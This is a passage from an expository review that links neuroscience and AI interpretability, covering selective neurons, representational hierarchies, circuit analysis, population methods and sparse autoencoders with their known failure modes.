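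The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as $N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the total number of neurons and $\alpha$ was between 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Over that fiftyfold increase, the formula gives 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of the total falls by a factor of three to seven. Untrained networks showed no such trend.

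Rosetta neurons also became more selective as model size increased, while other neurons stayed unselective in language models and became less selective in vision models. This widening gap is more informative than the gap itself, because we would expect some difference between the groups anyway. A neuron that mixes features in a way specific to its own network will rarely have a counterpart in another.

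Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model in which features compete for neurons. They rank features by importance, assume that importance falls with rank $r$ as $r^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1$, and give the network a limited budget, proportional to $N$, for separating features. If making a feature cleaner brings diminishing returns, the network does best to separate the most important features, down to a rank proportional to $N^{1/\beta}$, and leave the rest mixed. As $N$ grows, the network separates more features, and those already separated become cleaner. The observed exponents correspond to values of $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

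If this is right, researchers will keep finding interpretable neurons in larger models, but these neurons will make up a smaller share of each model. However, the evidence on selectivity is indirect. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how far each neuron's output weights favoured a few words or word pieces. For vision models, they asked another AI model, GPT-5.4, whether the 20 images that activated a neuron most strongly showed a single coherent feature.

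### What the top examples leave out

Dravid and colleagues also tested two neurons as detectors of the programming language JavaScript. Both responded to JavaScript in the text the researchers had used to find them, but only one was a Rosetta neuron. On a new collection of code in several languages, the Rosetta neuron scored 0.98 out of 1 at picking out JavaScript, while the other scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for choosing at random. The second neuron seemed to respond to web programming and related languages more generally, which the first collection had not revealed.

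Weaker responses also make single neurons hard to interpret. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) reports that, for most neurons in two visual areas of the macaque brain, a description in words was enough to generate new images at the extremes of the neuron's range. This is good evidence that many single cells respond selectively to features that can be described in words, although the test relied on predicted responses to the new images. The test also covers only the extremes, so it doesn't show what the much more common responses in between represent.

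CLIP's neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to his associates, including Mike Pence. Under Barlow's fifth dogma, these weak responses would be a sign of uncertainty, but Goh and colleagues interpret them as associations and think the response to Pence helps to represent him. Most of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, and the model represents them by combining neurons for related things.

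For another CLIP neuron, which responds to East Africa, Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images without knowing how strongly each one excited it. The strongest responses were to flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium responses, which are much more common, seemed to be mostly to the ethnicity of people in the pictures. Anyone who named the neuron using only its top images would have missed what most often excites it.

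## Comparing layers and populations: representational hierarchies

Labeling one unit doesn't explain how the network builds that unit's response or what the rest of the layer represents. Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers usually explain how the response is built by describing a representational hierarchy, in which later stages represent more abstract properties built from those in earlier stages.

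### Simple and complex cells

The idea goes back to Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper, for which they recorded 303 cells. They classed 233 as simple, because a map of each cell's excitatory and inhibitory regions roughly predicted its response to any shape. The other 70 were complex, and mapping them with small spots of light rarely worked. One complex cell did not respond to spots of any size, but a horizontal slit placed almost anywhere in a region three degrees across affected it.

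Hubel and Wiesel explained simple and complex cells by their inputs. In their model, a simple cell adds up signals from several cells in the lateral geniculate body, the relay between eye and cortex. These cells have round receptive fields whose centres lie along a line, so the simple cell responds best to a slit along that line. A complex cell that responds to vertical edges receives signals from several simple cells that prefer vertical edges at slightly different positions. Any one of them can excite it, so it responds to a vertical edge anywhere in their combined region.

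A cell becomes more selective by adding up aligned inputs and less selective by pooling over positions. Hubel and Wiesel speculated that later cells might pool the outputs of complex cells and respond to a whole form wherever it appeared. The brain would then not need thousands of detectors for each form, one for every position.

They called these wiring schemes tentative because they had not traced the connections. They wrote that the ideal approach would be to find out what a cortical cell responds to and then examine every cell that sends it input, but the available techniques seemed "hopelessly inadequate" for this.

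By 1991 anatomists had traced enough connections to apply the idea of a hierarchy to whole brain areas. *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex* (Felleman and Van Essen, 1991) compiled 305 reported connections among 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, about 31% of those possible. The cortex is a stack of cell layers, and connections up the visual pathway tend to start and end in different layers from connections back down. Felleman and Van Essen used these patterns to arrange the areas in ten levels. About 10% of the connections did not fit cleanly, and Felleman and Van Essen could not tell whether these were real exceptions or errors in the data. Claus Hilgetag and colleagues later found about 150,000 orderings that fitted the data equally well.

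Their map looks much less like a one-way sequence than the word "hierarchy" suggests. Most connections run in both directions and many skip levels, so a signal could in principle get from the bottom to the top with only one relay.

### The neocognitron

Fukushima (1980) built Hubel and Wiesel's scheme into an artificial network in *Neocognitron*. The network's "S-cells" correspond to simple cells, and each detects a pattern at one place. Its "C-cells" correspond to complex cells, and each responds strongly whenever at least one of a group of neighbouring S-cells does. The network has a 16-by-16 input grid followed by three pairs of S and C layers, and the cells in each layer form 24 sheets. All the S-cells in a sheet have the same incoming weights, shifted to their own positions, so together they detect one pattern wherever it appears.

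To recognise a letter A, for example, some first-stage cells might detect its pointed top and others the two junctions where the crossbar meets the sides. A second-stage S-cell responds only if all three parts are present in roughly the right arrangement. The C-cells in between tolerate small shifts in each part's position. By the last stage, a single cell responds to an A anywhere on the grid.

The network learned without a teacher, by strengthening the inputs of whichever S-cells responded most. After 20 presentations each of the digits 0 to 4, it had one output cell for each digit and still recognised the digits when Fukushima moved or distorted them. With all ten digits it worked only if he adjusted the parameters and presented the patterns with care. He suspected that 24 sheets were too few, but his computer did not have enough memory for more.

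Fukushima knew there was already evidence against the biological model, because some complex cells receive signals directly from the geniculate body. He kept the hierarchy as a description of the main flow of information.

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network with similar shared weights, and convolutional networks of this kind later dominated image recognition. This is a strong case of neuroscience influencing how networks are built, although interpreting them was a separate matter. In a convolutional network, only the features come from training. Units in later layers receive input from more of the picture because engineers wired them that way, so finding larger receptive fields there is not evidence about learning.

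### From curves to cars and dogs

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2013) examined those features in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, which Sharkey counts among the earliest works of mechanistic interpretability. They found the images that most strongly activated a unit, then traced the activation back through the network to the pixels responsible. Units in the second of five layers responded to corners and other combinations of edges and colours. Those in the third responded to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to features such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects in various poses.

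The order fits a hierarchy, but it doesn't show that the network built its dog faces from the textures one layer below. Testing that requires examining the connections. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined them in InceptionV1, in effect carrying out the study that Hubel and Wiesel had thought impossible. They proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

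One of their examples is a family of curve detectors, each of which responds to curves in one orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. These detectors get their input mainly from detectors for lines and simpler curves. A 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects an early curve detector to a later one. When both prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid trace out the curve. The later unit therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at the positions they would occupy along a longer curve.

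Their car detector is easier to work through. It receives input from units for windows, wheels and car bodies. Windows excite it at the top of its field and inhibit it at the bottom, while wheels do the reverse. Suppose we leave out the body, reduce the field to two positions and give every weight a size of 1. The activation is then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\text{window}_{\text{top}}-\text{window}_{\text{bottom}}+\text{wheel}_{\text{bottom}}-\text{wheel}_{\text{top}}\right).$$

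An upright car gives 2, and an upside-down car gives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. A pile of wheels that fills both positions also gives 0. Windows above an empty space give 1, so the unit would respond weakly to half a car unless a bias raised its threshold.

The dog-head circuit adds the pooling step. One pathway detects left-facing heads, another detects right-facing heads, and a later unit responds to either. This unit generalises over head direction as a complex cell generalises over position.

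Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) further tested their account of the curve detectors in *Curve Circuits* by building an artificial version with all the weights set by hand. The handmade units responded much like the learned ones to synthetic curves of many radii and orientations, so the algorithm they described works. It is less certain that this algorithm fully explains the detectors in InceptionV1, because those also have many smaller weights that Olah and colleagues could not explain.

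InceptionV1 has a dedicated car detector, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues attributed this to superposition. This step does not fit a strict hierarchy, in which units become cleaner and more abstract with each layer.

### Comparing whole populations

Tracing circuits is slow and depends on finding units with clear labels. Methods that treat a population as a whole avoid both problems, but they need a way to compare populations that share no units.

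Representational similarity analysis compares two populations by which stimuli evoke similar responses in each. Researchers present the same stimuli to both populations and calculate, within each, how dissimilar the responses to every pair of stimuli are, often as 1 minus the correlation between the two responses. They then correlate the two sets of dissimilarities.

Here are invented responses to three pictures from a layer of four units and a brain area with five recorded cells.

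| Picture | Layer | Brain area |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Dog | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Car | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 5, 4, 3, 1, 2 |

In the layer, the responses to the cat and the dog have a correlation of 0.8, so their dissimilarity, one minus the correlation, is 0.2. The same formula gives the dissimilarities of the other pairs.

| Pair | Dissimilarity in the layer | Dissimilarity in the brain area |
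|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cat and car | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Dog and car | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.96, which suggests that the two systems represent the pictures in nearly the same way. Researchers often correlate the ranks of the dissimilarities instead of their values. Here the rank correlation is only 0.5, because the car is furthest from the dog in the layer but furthest from the cat in the brain area. Real studies use many more stimuli, which makes the results more stable, but the choice of measure can still affect which model looks most like the brain.

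Neuroscientists use multi-voxel pattern analysis to test whether a population carries a particular kind of information. A voxel is one of the small blocks into which a scan divides the brain. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues scanned people while they looked at faces, houses, cats, chairs and other objects. They split the data in half and used the average pattern for each category in one half to identify the categories in the other. They were right in about 96% of comparisons between two categories. They did almost as well after leaving out the voxels that responded most strongly to the category in question, so the information was not confined to those voxels.

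A linear probe applies the same logic to a network's activations $\mathbf h$. To detect whether a word is a noun, for example, one uses labelled examples to fit a vector $\mathbf w$ and a number $b$ in

$$p(\text{noun})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h+b)}},$$

and then measures how often the probe is right on new words.

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. A linear probe misses anything the network encodes nonlinearly, while a more flexible probe can find such codes but may also learn the task by itself. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the extreme example of captioning systems that feed the output of a fixed image network into a language model. One could regard the language model as a very large probe of the image network, but much of the ability to write captions would come from the language model itself. John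 Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) suggested checking for this by giving each word an arbitrary label and training the same probe on those labels. If the probe does nearly as well on them as on the real labels, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

### Matching model layers to visual areas

Daniel Yamins and colleagues (2014) compared the stages of an artificial network with those of the macaque's visual system in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from inferior temporal cortex, near the top of the pathway for recognising objects, and from V4, an earlier area, while the animals viewed 5,760 images. Without using these recordings, they optimised a convolutional network to recognise objects. For each recording site, they then fitted a weighted sum of a layer's units to the responses and tested its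 predictions on other images.

The network's top layer predicted 48.5% of the variance in inferior temporal cortex that was not due to noise, roughly twice as much as the best earlier models. The layer below it best matched V4, predicting 51.7%. The network's stages followed the same order as the brain's, even though it had learned only to recognise objects. About half of the variance in each area remained unexplained, and fitting separate weights for every site made the comparison very flexible.

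Later studies cast doubt on the match between stages. In 2021 Soma Nonaka and colleagues scored 29 image networks on how closely the order of their layers followed the order of human visual areas, and found that networks that were better at recognising images tended to score worse. Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love (2022) ran a harder test in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*. They translated brain activity into the activations of a layer and let the network finish classifying the picture from there. Every visual region they tried, including the earliest, worked best as a substitute for a later layer. Sexton and Love think the early regions receive information about the object's category from later ones, through the kind of downward connections that are common in Felleman and Van Essen's map but absent from purely feedforward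 networks.

Crook and Kästner argue in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that there is no fundamental trade-off between predicting the brain and understanding it, even though a network that matches the brain well may seem to replace one black box with another. That seems right, but understanding requires further work on the network, because a percentage of explained variance doesn't provide it.

### Depth in language models

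Transformers are a better test of whether hierarchies arise through learning, because even the first layer can use information from distant tokens. Some kind of progression still occurs. *Understanding Large Language Models* gives the example of "bat", whose vector may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text.

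According to an influential 2019 proposal, BERT, an early transformer from Google, processes language in the same order as a traditional language-processing program. Probes for surface properties of the text worked best in early layers, probes for syntax in later ones, and probes for meaning later still. Davies and Khakzar call this the pipeline hypothesis, and point out that it relies on treating a probe's accuracy as a measure of what the model represents. When Jingcheng Niu and colleagues re-examined the evidence in 2022, they found no conclusive support for such a clear separation, and argued that depth alone was a poor explanation of how BERT works.

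The design of a transformer gives some reason to expect blurred stages. In a strict hierarchy, each stage works only on the output of the previous one, but the layers of a transformer all share the residual stream, and a skip connection carries it past each layer unchanged. A signal can go through each layer or around it, so every layer doubles the number of possible routes. With $n$ layers there are $2^n$ routes, and most of them use only about half the layers.

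Networks with skip connections often tolerate the loss of individual layers. In 2016 Andreas Veit and colleagues removed single blocks of layers from a trained image network with skip connections, and its accuracy usually barely changed. Removing a layer from a network without them reduced accuracy to about chance. Vedang Lad and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers of language models or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy. The models were more sensitive to changes in the first and last layers. Lad and colleagues still saw four overlapping stages, in which a model combines tokens into larger units, builds features, turns them into candidates for the next token and then narrows the candidates down.

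On this account, abstraction rises and then falls, because a language model has to end with a specific token. Oscar Skean and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Layer by Layer*, where representations from the middle layers were often more useful for other tasks than those from the last layer. Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2025) were more sceptical in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They found that in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, layers in the second half contributed much less to the stream than those in the first. They also fitted linear maps from a shallow model to a deeper one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seemed to spread similar computations over more layers instead of adding levels of abstraction.

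Language models therefore have stages in a loose statistical sense. There is much weaker evidence that they have the kind of hierarchy seen in vision models, where one can trace how features for windows and wheels combine into a feature for cars.

### Circuits of cells or spaces of activity

In *Two views on the cognitive brain* (2021), the neuroscientists David Barack and John Krakauer distinguish two ways of explaining thought and behaviour. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, traces specific connections between specific neurons. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, treats the activity of a population of neurons as a point in a space and explains behaviour by how activity moves within or between such spaces. In this view, individual neurons matter mainly because they make the space possible.

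Olah and colleagues' circuits are Sherringtonian in spirit, although their features can be directions instead of single neurons. The Hopfieldian view came into interpretability as representation engineering, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. To study honesty, for example, they recorded a model's activations on prompts that called for honest and dishonest statements, and found the main direction in which the activations differed. They could then monitor the model's activations along that direction or push them along it.

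He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe representation engineering as inspired by the Hopfieldian view, which makes it one of the clearer cases of borrowing from neuroscience. It is less clear whether interpretability also borrowed the wider shift from studying single neurons to studying the geometry of populations. *Towards a Unified Interpretability of Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* attributes this shift, which both fields made, to "convergent evolution", which would mean that they made it independently.

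### Counting on a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) combined the two views in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025. They examined how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model receives tokens without their character counts. It has to count the characters on the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits in the remaining space.

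A linear probe on an early layer explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count ($R^2 = 0.985$), even though the model doesn't store the count along a straight line. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. They call the curve a manifold, a shape that looks like a straight line up close. Erasing those six dimensions mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks, and moving the activations to the point for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

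The curve makes it easier to compare the count with the width. An attention head compares two tokens by multiplying each one's vector by a matrix and taking the dot product of the results. If the count $i$ and the width $k$ were single numbers, the dot product would be a multiple of $ik$, which keeps growing and has no peak near the end of the line. Now put the numbers on a circle, as a simplified version of the model's curve, so that $i$ becomes $(\cos\alpha i,\ \sin\alpha i)$ and $k$ likewise. The head can rotate the count forward by $\varepsilon$ characters before comparing, which gives

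$$\cos\big(\alpha(i+\varepsilon-k)\big).$$

This is largest when the count is $\varepsilon$ characters short of the width, whatever the width is.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. The rotation raised the maximum cosine similarity between the directions for counts and widths from about 0.25 to nearly 1, and in the best-matched pairs the count was slightly below the width. Several heads used different offsets and together estimated the space left more precisely than any one could alone. Near the end of the model, the space left and the length of the next word lay in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary could separate words that fit from words that did not.

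One can also describe the curve with ten features, each active over a range of counts. For example, one responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to about 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. They compare the features that respond to the approaching end of the line to boundary cells, which fire at a certain distance from a wall. The ten features' ranges also widen as the count rises, much as brains represent larger numbers less precisely.

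The researchers began with only probes and interventions and made little progress, because they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They learned what to look for from features found without supervision. They describe the model's early layers as a kind of perception, which fits the idea of processing in stages, but they studied only one task in one model.

### Similar geometry, different mechanisms

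The likeness to place cells is weak evidence that the model and the brain count in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled all the others. The points settled into a similar rippled curve. Any system that must fit a long ordered series into a few dimensions while keeping distant values distinct may therefore arrive at this shape, however it computes the values.

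The model computes them in a way that suits text. Several attention heads in the first layer attend to the last line break, each over a different range, and the sum of their outputs gives a first estimate of the count. Knowing this, the researchers could look for inputs that would disrupt the heads, a test that the shape of the curve would not have suggested. They found that the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, drew some heads' attention away from the line break. Inserting it into ordinary prose disrupted the model's prediction.

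Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that whether a system implements a computation depends on its causal structure. Roughly, one pairs each variable in a proposed algorithm with a part of the system. The pairing is correct if changing the part affects the system in the same way that changing the variable would affect the algorithm.

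Activations alone can't show which units a network uses to compute its output. For example, two networks could each have two hidden units that always hold the same count, with the first network computing its output from unit 1 and the second from unit 2. Their activations and outputs would be identical on every input, so representational similarity analysis would give a perfect match and any probe would work equally well on both. But changing unit 1 would alter the output of only the first network.

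## Decomposing population activity: sparse coding from visual cortex to language models

A probe can find only the properties that a researcher thinks to look for. To find features that nobody has specified in advance, researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). SAEs grew out of an attempt to explain why the visual cortex contains the cells that Hubel and Wiesel found.

### Efficient coding

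Neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to have similar brightness, so a list of pixel values is highly redundant. The efficient coding hypothesis, which Horace Barlow developed around 1960, holds that sensory neurons reduce this redundancy by representing the input with quantities that are as independent of one another as possible.

An obvious way to look for such quantities is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. On small patches of photographs, PCA yields patterns that spread across the whole patch, and most of them look nothing like the receptive field of a known cortical cell. Olshausen and Field explained why in their 1996 paper *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. PCA considers only correlations between pairs of pixels, but an edge is a relation among many pixels. They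 got identical-looking components from images that had the same mix of coarse and fine detail as natural scenes, but with its positions scrambled to remove the edges.

Olshausen and Field guessed that natural images have a sparse structure, meaning that a few elements from a large set are enough to describe any one image. They wrote an image $I$ as a sum of elements $\phi_i$ (together called a dictionary) with coefficients $a_i$, and looked for the dictionary and coefficients that minimise

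$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, where $\sigma$ sets the scale of the coefficients and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters. They tried several functions for $S$, including $|x|$ and $\log(1+x^2)$, with similar results. Both favour activity concentrated in few coefficients. For example, with $|x|$ and $\sigma=1$, the penalty is 2 for the coefficients $(1,1)$ and 1.41 for $(1.41,\,0)$, which has the same total squared activity.

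The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first adjusts the coefficients for each image, keeping the dictionary fixed, until the loss stops falling. It then fixes the coefficients and changes every dictionary element slightly in the direction that reduces the remaining error, averaged over many images. Olshausen and Field first tested the algorithm on artificial images they had built from known elements, and it recovered those elements. They then trained a dictionary of 192 elements on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest.

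Nearly all the elements became small, oriented bars and edges at various scales. The researchers mapped each coefficient's response with single spots, much as a physiologist would map a cell. The resulting receptive fields resembled those of simple cells reasonably well but were less elongated, averaging 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice as long for real cells.

Two goals, preserving information and keeping the code sparse, are enough to produce the main spatial properties of simple cells, even though the cost function includes nothing specific to edges or neurons. The result does not establish whether the cortex actually pursues those goals. Olshausen and Field also left some properties unexplained, such as the preference of some simple cells for one direction of movement and the behaviour of complex cells.

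### More elements than dimensions

A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more elements than the data have dimensions. As in compressed sensing, the same input then has many exact descriptions, and the sparsity penalty selects one. For example, a dictionary for points in a plane might have the three elements $\mathbf d_1=(1,0)$, $\mathbf d_2=(0,1)$ and $\mathbf d_3=(0.6,0.8)$. The point $(0.6,0.8)$ can be written as $0.6\,\mathbf d_1+0.8\,\mathbf d_2$, with coefficients that add up to 1.4, or as $\mathbf d_3$ alone, with a coefficient of 1. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients selects the second description. The coefficient of $\mathbf d_1$ is therefore zero, even though the point's dot product with $\mathbf d_1$ is 0.6.

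A coefficient in an overcomplete code therefore depends on which other elements are available, and no fixed weighted sum of the input can reproduce it. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) offered this as a possible explanation for the mild nonlinearities that physiologists had measured in simple cells. A large dictionary is attractive mainly because it can contain a separate element for each kind of structure in the data. Lewicki and Sejnowski made the related point in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* that overcomplete dictionaries can better approximate the distribution of the data.

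The content of the dictionary also depends on its size. In *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* (2009), Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland trained dictionaries on patches with about 100 effective dimensions. The dictionary with 100 elements contained the familiar edges, while the one with ten times as many, about 1% of them active at once, contained three families: long ridges, round blobs and gratings. Interpretability researchers later ran into a similar problem with language models.

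### One forward pass instead of a search

Sparse coding has to search for the best coefficients for every input. An SAE replaces the search with a small neural network. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used, an encoder computes the coefficients $\mathbf f$ from an activation vector $\mathbf x$ in one step, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

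$$\mathbf f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf x-\mathbf b_d)+\mathbf b_e\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf x}=W_d\,\mathbf f+\mathbf b_d .$$

Training adjusts both weight matrices and both biases to minimise

$$\lVert\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i .$$

This is Olshausen and Field's cost with $S(x)=|x|$, except that the coefficients can't be negative. The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary, and they have length 1 because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the columns, without making the coefficients sparser. Researchers call each column, together with its coefficient, a feature, but they disagree about whether it matches anything the model uses as a unit.

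The main advantage of the SAE's encoder over a search is speed. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors and found that more data made the features sharper. They also worried that a search might be "too strong", because it could recover features that the model cannot access. The encoder is less likely to do this because it is only about as powerful as a single layer of the model.

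The cost of the shortcut is visible in the three-element example. Suppose an encoder unit with weights $\mathbf e$ reports the strength of $\mathbf d_3$ correctly however strong or weak it is. Then its bias must be zero and

$$\mathbf e\cdot\mathbf d_3=0.6\,(\mathbf e\cdot\mathbf d_1)+0.8\,(\mathbf e\cdot\mathbf d_2)=1,$$

so at least one of $\mathbf e\cdot\mathbf d_1$ and $\mathbf e\cdot\mathbf d_2$ is positive, and the unit also responds when only that element is present. A negative bias can suppress the false alarm, but then the unit misses weak instances of $\mathbf d_3$. A search avoids this by comparing the three elements with one another.

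### First uses on language models

In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, extended sparse coding from images to language models by applying it to a transformer. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed SAEs as a way to undo superposition. They showed that an SAE could recover known features from toy data, and tried the method on a small language model. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models in 2023. The SAE features scored higher on an automated test of interpretability than neurons or the directions that PCA finds.

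Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on it. They had first considered training a model without superposition, but found that this would not guarantee interpretable neurons. For example, suppose a model has one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each followed by a different token. The average prediction loss is $\tfrac34\ln3\approx0.82$ if the neuron fires for one feature and $\ln2\approx0.69$ if it fires for two. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition.

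One of the team scored how interpretable features and neurons were without knowing which were which. He scored 412 sets of examples, taken from the whole range of activations rather than just the strongest. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable, while 0 meant that he could not guess what the neuron represented. In an automated test, Claude used a description of each feature or neuron to pick out the tokens it made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

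One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron was nearly as specific to Arabic script, so someone examining the model neuron by neuron would have missed the feature.

In 2024 researchers applied the method to production models. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They had another Claude model rate how well descriptions of selected features fitted the text that activated them. One feature responded to programming errors in several computer languages but not to misspelled English. Roughly two thirds of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated on a large sample of text. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI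 trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power, so the SAE was discarding a good deal of information that GPT-4 used.

### Shrinkage, splitting and absorption

As researchers examined more dictionaries, they found results that were hard to reconcile with the idea that an SAE simply lists a model's features.

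The simplest is shrinkage, which follows from the penalty. If one feature is present with strength $s$, the SAE minimises $(s-f)^2+\lambda f$, and the best answer is

$$f=s-\frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

With $\lambda=0.4$, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.8, and one weaker than 0.2 is set to zero. Newer designs largely avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients, while a JumpReLU SAE gives each feature a learned threshold and leaves values above it unchanged.

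Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues' 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled them until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction they had not thought to look for. The next dictionary, with 16,384 features, split base64 further, so there was no obvious size at which to stop.

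Absorption is more troublesome. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S but did not activate on "short". A feature specific to that word had taken over the information about its first letter. This kind of absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" by two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of 2, while one feature pointing along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of 1.41. Anyone who used the S feature as a detector would have no warning of the exceptions, because its label fits nearly all the examples that activate it.

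### Is there a correct dictionary?

Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAE features are not canonical, meaning that they are neither complete nor indivisible. Larger dictionaries did more than add detail to a fixed list, since some of their features contained information that smaller ones had missed. When the researchers trained a second SAE on the dictionary of the first, it split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

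*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026) gives the most developed reply. It assumes that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of atoms, and proves that, at a suitable sparsity and under certain conditions on the data, a dictionary that is too small will still recover the most common atoms rather than combinations of them. For example, separate elements for "tree" and "pavement" work better than a combined one, even if the two often appear together. The combined element would save space, but describing a tree on its own would then require a second element to cancel the pavement.

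If so, many features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. On two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for PCA. In some cases, a broad feature that had split in a medium-sized dictionary reappeared in a larger one, as the theory predicts. These results are good evidence against the view that features keep splitting as dictionaries grow. But they leave about 30% of the small dictionaries' features unaccounted for, and the tests did not cover models that generate text.

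Changing only the random starting weights also changes the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

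In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens to the missing features. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, but the dictionaries were smaller and the rule for matching features was different. The unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and the like. Deleting them harmed the reconstruction much less than deleting stable features, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable ones.

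Although the unstable features changed from run to run, together they spanned nearly the same subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAE finds the right subspace, but that nothing favors one set of axes within it over another. To test whether this could cause the instability, they generated 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature learned for the plane had only about a one in four chance of reappearing. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

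With more training, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off near 8%. SAEs with the older penalty were more reproducible, with almost no unstable features, but less complete. At a similar sparsity, they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

### What a good reconstruction can show

Researchers often test an SAE by replacing the real activations with its reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf x}$ and running the rest of the model. Bricken and colleagues reported that their main dictionary preserved 79% of the layer's benefit to prediction, and that their largest preserved 94.5%. A high score shows that the reconstruction keeps most of the information the later layers need on the kind of text tested.

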